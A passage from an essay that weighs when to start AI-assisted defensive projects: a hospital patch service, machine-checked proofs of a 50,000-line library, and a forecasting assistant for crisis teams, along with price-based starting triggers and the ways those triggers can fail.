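The search for more flaws can wait. If the service fixes one flaw a week, the 40 it already knows about will take 40 weeks. Starting the search when eight weeks of work remain would cut the search's cost from $500,000 to about $100,000 and allow the use of a better model. The most dangerous flaw might not be among the 40, but a small search now, limited to software that anyone can reach over the internet, would reduce that risk.

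Whether the service is worth having depends mostly on the cost of installation. With the figures in the table, the project costs $6.5 million and pays for itself after about five months of full protection. But Red Hat points out that the same faulty component can be in dozens of applications. If each hospital had to update five applications per flaw, the project would cost $22.5 million and take 18 months to pay for itself. In that case, a hospital that planned to replace its systems within a year should install only the most urgent fixes.

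### Proving a library correct

The second project is a set of machine-checked proofs for a widely used 50,000-line library. The team works with the library's maintainers on the code people already run, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to switch to a new version.

Published figures give only a very wide range for the cost of a full proof. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines. At that rate, people would need about 115 person-years for this library, or $23 million at $200,000 a year. The low end is the cost of having a model write out the finished proof once. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* gives seL4's ratio of proof to code as 23 to 1, which would make this library's proof 1.15 million lines long. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives a price of $20 per million output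 tokens, so at 20 tokens a line the proof would cost $460. The real cost is somewhere in between, because the model also has to read the code and make many failed attempts.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Proof that existing tests can't crash the library | $50,000, 1 month, nearly all AI labor |
| Specification of correct behavior | $300,000, 6 months, mostly people |
| Full proof against the specification | $1 million, 2 months, all AI labor |
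| Chance of harm the no-crash proof prevents | 1% a year of losing $50 million |
| Further chance of harm the full proof prevents | 1% a year of losing $50 million |

Each proof prevents an expected loss of $0.5 million a year. Waiting to do the no-crash proof saves money at a rate of only $0.13 million a year, so the team should do it now. For the full proof, waiting at first saves 2.56 × $1 million, or $2.56 million a year. The best wait is

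ln(2.56 / 0.5) / 2.56 ≈ 0.64 years, or about 7.6 months

By then the proof costs about $195,000. Waiting adds $319,000 in expected loss, but the team is still $486,000 better off than if it had started today.

The specification takes six months and has to be ready by month 7.6, so the team must begin it within about seven weeks. It may as well begin now, because the specification is useful before the proof exists. Tolmach and Klaus explain that once a team has a formal model of its software, it can test the real program against that model. They describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize some of the company's software. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, though Tolmach and Klaus caution that this didn't show the code was correct.

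AI could shorten this stage too. In *lf-lean*, people defined a single method for generating each task's specification, and Theorem Labs reports verifying work 350 times as fast as by hand. But the tasks were all of one kind, translating from one proof language to another. A library's functions do different things, so people will probably have to make more of the decisions separately.

Starting the full proof now would be better than waiting if the chance of harm it prevents were above about 5% a year instead of 1%, or if the proof already cost less than $195,000. The team can check the cost by proving a small part of the library. How fast the cost falls affects the gain from waiting more than it affects the decision. If the cost only halved each year, waiting 5.7 months would still be best, but it would leave the team only $43,000 better off.

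### A forecasting assistant for a crisis team

The third project is an AI assistant that makes forecasts, such as how likely a flood or an outbreak is to overwhelm a region's hospitals. Forethought thinks assistants like this could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people understand fast-changing situations. But even accurate forecasts won't help if the officials in charge don't trust them.

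The government wants the assistant in use in 18 months. All the inputs here are assumptions.

| Stage | Cost today | Time | Share AI can do | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of forecasts and outcomes | $200,000 | 12 months | Very little | Now |
| Rules for data access and decisions | $300,000 | 9 months | None | Month 3 |
| Assistant software | $1.5 million | 6 months | 90% | Month 6 |
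| Training and exercises | $500,000 | 6 months | None | Month 12 |

If there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis in which a better forecast would save $100 million, and a 25% chance that the team would act on the forecast, the assistant is worth $2.5 million a year.

The log has to start first because nobody can make the forecast events happen sooner. For each question, the team would write down its own forecast, get one from an ordinary commercial model, and later record which was closer. If the two were equally good, the model's forecast would be closer on between 40 and 60 of 100 questions about 96% of the time. It has to be closer on more than 60 before the team can be fairly confident that the model is better. At two resolved questions a week, reaching 100 takes almost a year.

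The team should also save the information it had when it made each forecast. It can then test a later model on the same questions in a day, provided the outcomes aren't in that model's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute keeps a similar record for AI progress, with a panel of 100 to 200 experts and skilled forecasters. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said she was excited about the panel because it can show over time whose predictions were right.

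Forethought recommends automating tasks that come up often and have clear inputs and outputs. Weekly river levels fit this description better than a once-in-a-decade disaster. A good record on river levels is only weak evidence that the assistant will be right about the disaster, so the plan includes six months of exercises.

The government should wait to build the software. If it built the assistant today, the assistant would be ready in month 6 but would go unused until the log and the rules were finished. Starting in month 6 causes no delay and cuts the software's cost by $976,000, to about $524,000. If by then a better model can build the assistant in one month, the government can wait until month 11 and pay about $279,000.

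The decision to go ahead depends most on whether the team will act on the forecasts. At 25%, the whole project costs about $1.5 million and pays for itself after seven months of use. At 5%, that would take three years, and a newer tool would probably replace the assistant first. The government should therefore ask the officials who run the crisis team which decisions they would let the assistant influence. If there are none, the government should keep only the log, which also helps the human forecasters find their mistakes.

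### Should any of the three simply wait?

The library is the best candidate for waiting because AI can do so much of the work, but doing nothing for 7.6 months would still add more expected loss than it saved. The team would then need six months to write the specification, so the full proof would start around month 13.6 instead of month 7.6. That would make the proof $141,000 cheaper but add $250,000 in expected loss. Postponing the no-crash proof for 7.6 months would add another $319,000 in expected loss and save less than $50,000.

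Waiting would be right for a library that already had a no-crash proof and a published standard that completely defined its behavior, as one does for the zlib format. People would then have little left to prepare, and the team could work on something else until the full proof was easy enough to produce.

### Starting triggers

The best wait of 7.6 months is a forecast, and prices may fall faster or slower. A funder can instead set a *starting trigger*, a condition chosen in advance for beginning a postponed stage. Under the starting rule, the team should begin the full proof when its price falls to $195,000, which is the expected loss per year divided by the rate of decline.

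The team can test this on a 1,000-line sample of the library, once it has written the specification for that part. The sample is a fiftieth of the code, so the trigger is a model that can prove the sample correct for $3,900 or less, including failed attempts. The sample should be about as difficult as the rest of the code, since an easier one would set off the trigger too early.

| Postponed stage | Start when | Start sooner if |
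|---|---|---|
| Search for more flaws | Eight weeks of confirmed flaws remain | Attackers exploit similar software that nobody has searched |
| Full library proof | A model proves the sample for $3,900 or less | The chance of attack rises sharply |
| Forecasting assistant | Month 6, or month 11 if a trial shows it takes one month to build | The log and rules are ahead of schedule |

Every quarter, someone working for the funder would give the same sample to the best models the team can buy, and record the total cost and whether the proof checker accepted the result. If the assumptions are right, the four checks would cost about $20,000, $10,500, $5,500 and $2,900, or about $39,000 in total. The first would be especially useful because it would replace the $1 million guess with a measurement. The trigger would be met in month 9, a little later than the best date, but the delay would cost the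 team only about $7,000.

The checks also show how fast the price is falling, and the trigger depends on that rate. If the price only halves each year, waiting saves less, so the team should start once the sample costs about $14,400. The sample would cost $14,100 in month 6, so the team should start then.

The funder should measure the cost of the job instead of relying on the price per token. Franzen reports that Claude Opus 5.5's tokens cost 20% less than Opus 5's, but that Anthropic says typical jobs cost about 40% less, because the newer model also uses fewer tokens.

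A full quarterly check would also cover whether the chance of an attack has changed and whether the other stages are on schedule, since a trigger for starting the proof is no use if the specification is four months late.

### How triggers fail

A model can pass the test without being able to do the job. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer ran fuzz tests on a version of zlib that someone had proved correct in the proof language Lean. The tests found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. A trigger based only on whether the proof checker had accepted the proof would have missed this error. For the library, the funder could also pay testers to attack the sample for a few days before approving the rest.

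Benchmarks become less informative as models approach the top score, so Cotra would also track the work AI gets done, such as the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. The patch service could similarly count the hospitals that have installed a fix, as well as the fixes a model has written.

Actual results take time to appear, though, so the warning may come too late. Cotra calls observed productivity "a very late but also very clear signal". A quarterly check can add up to three months, and approval takes time too. Suppose a defense takes four months to build and install, and the funder needs two months to approve the money. In the worst case, the defense is ready

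3 + 2 + 4 = 9 months

after the first capable model appears. If attackers get an open-weight model with the same ability after 6.5 months, they have 2.5 months to attack before the defense is ready. With monthly checks and money approved in advance, the defense would be ready within five months. If the defense itself takes longer than 6.5 months, the funder needs an earlier trigger, such as a model completing half the steps of a simulated attack. Even that may fail, since models went from never breaking into AISI's hardest network to succeeding every time.

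Finally, someone may see that the trigger has been met but have no authority to act. Cotra said Open Philanthropy, with its layers of approval, might need a different process for a billion-dollar grant, but she didn't know what it would look like. A government would also have difficulty acting if its only evidence were a rumor from an AI company's staff, which Cotra thinks is too weak to justify a very costly decision.

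The funder can settle most of this when it sets the trigger. It can name one person to run the checks and another to release the money, each with a deputy, and let the payment go ahead unless the board objects within ten days. It should also confirm that the people who will do the work are available, since the OpenJS Foundation will probably take another break from security work around the end of the year.
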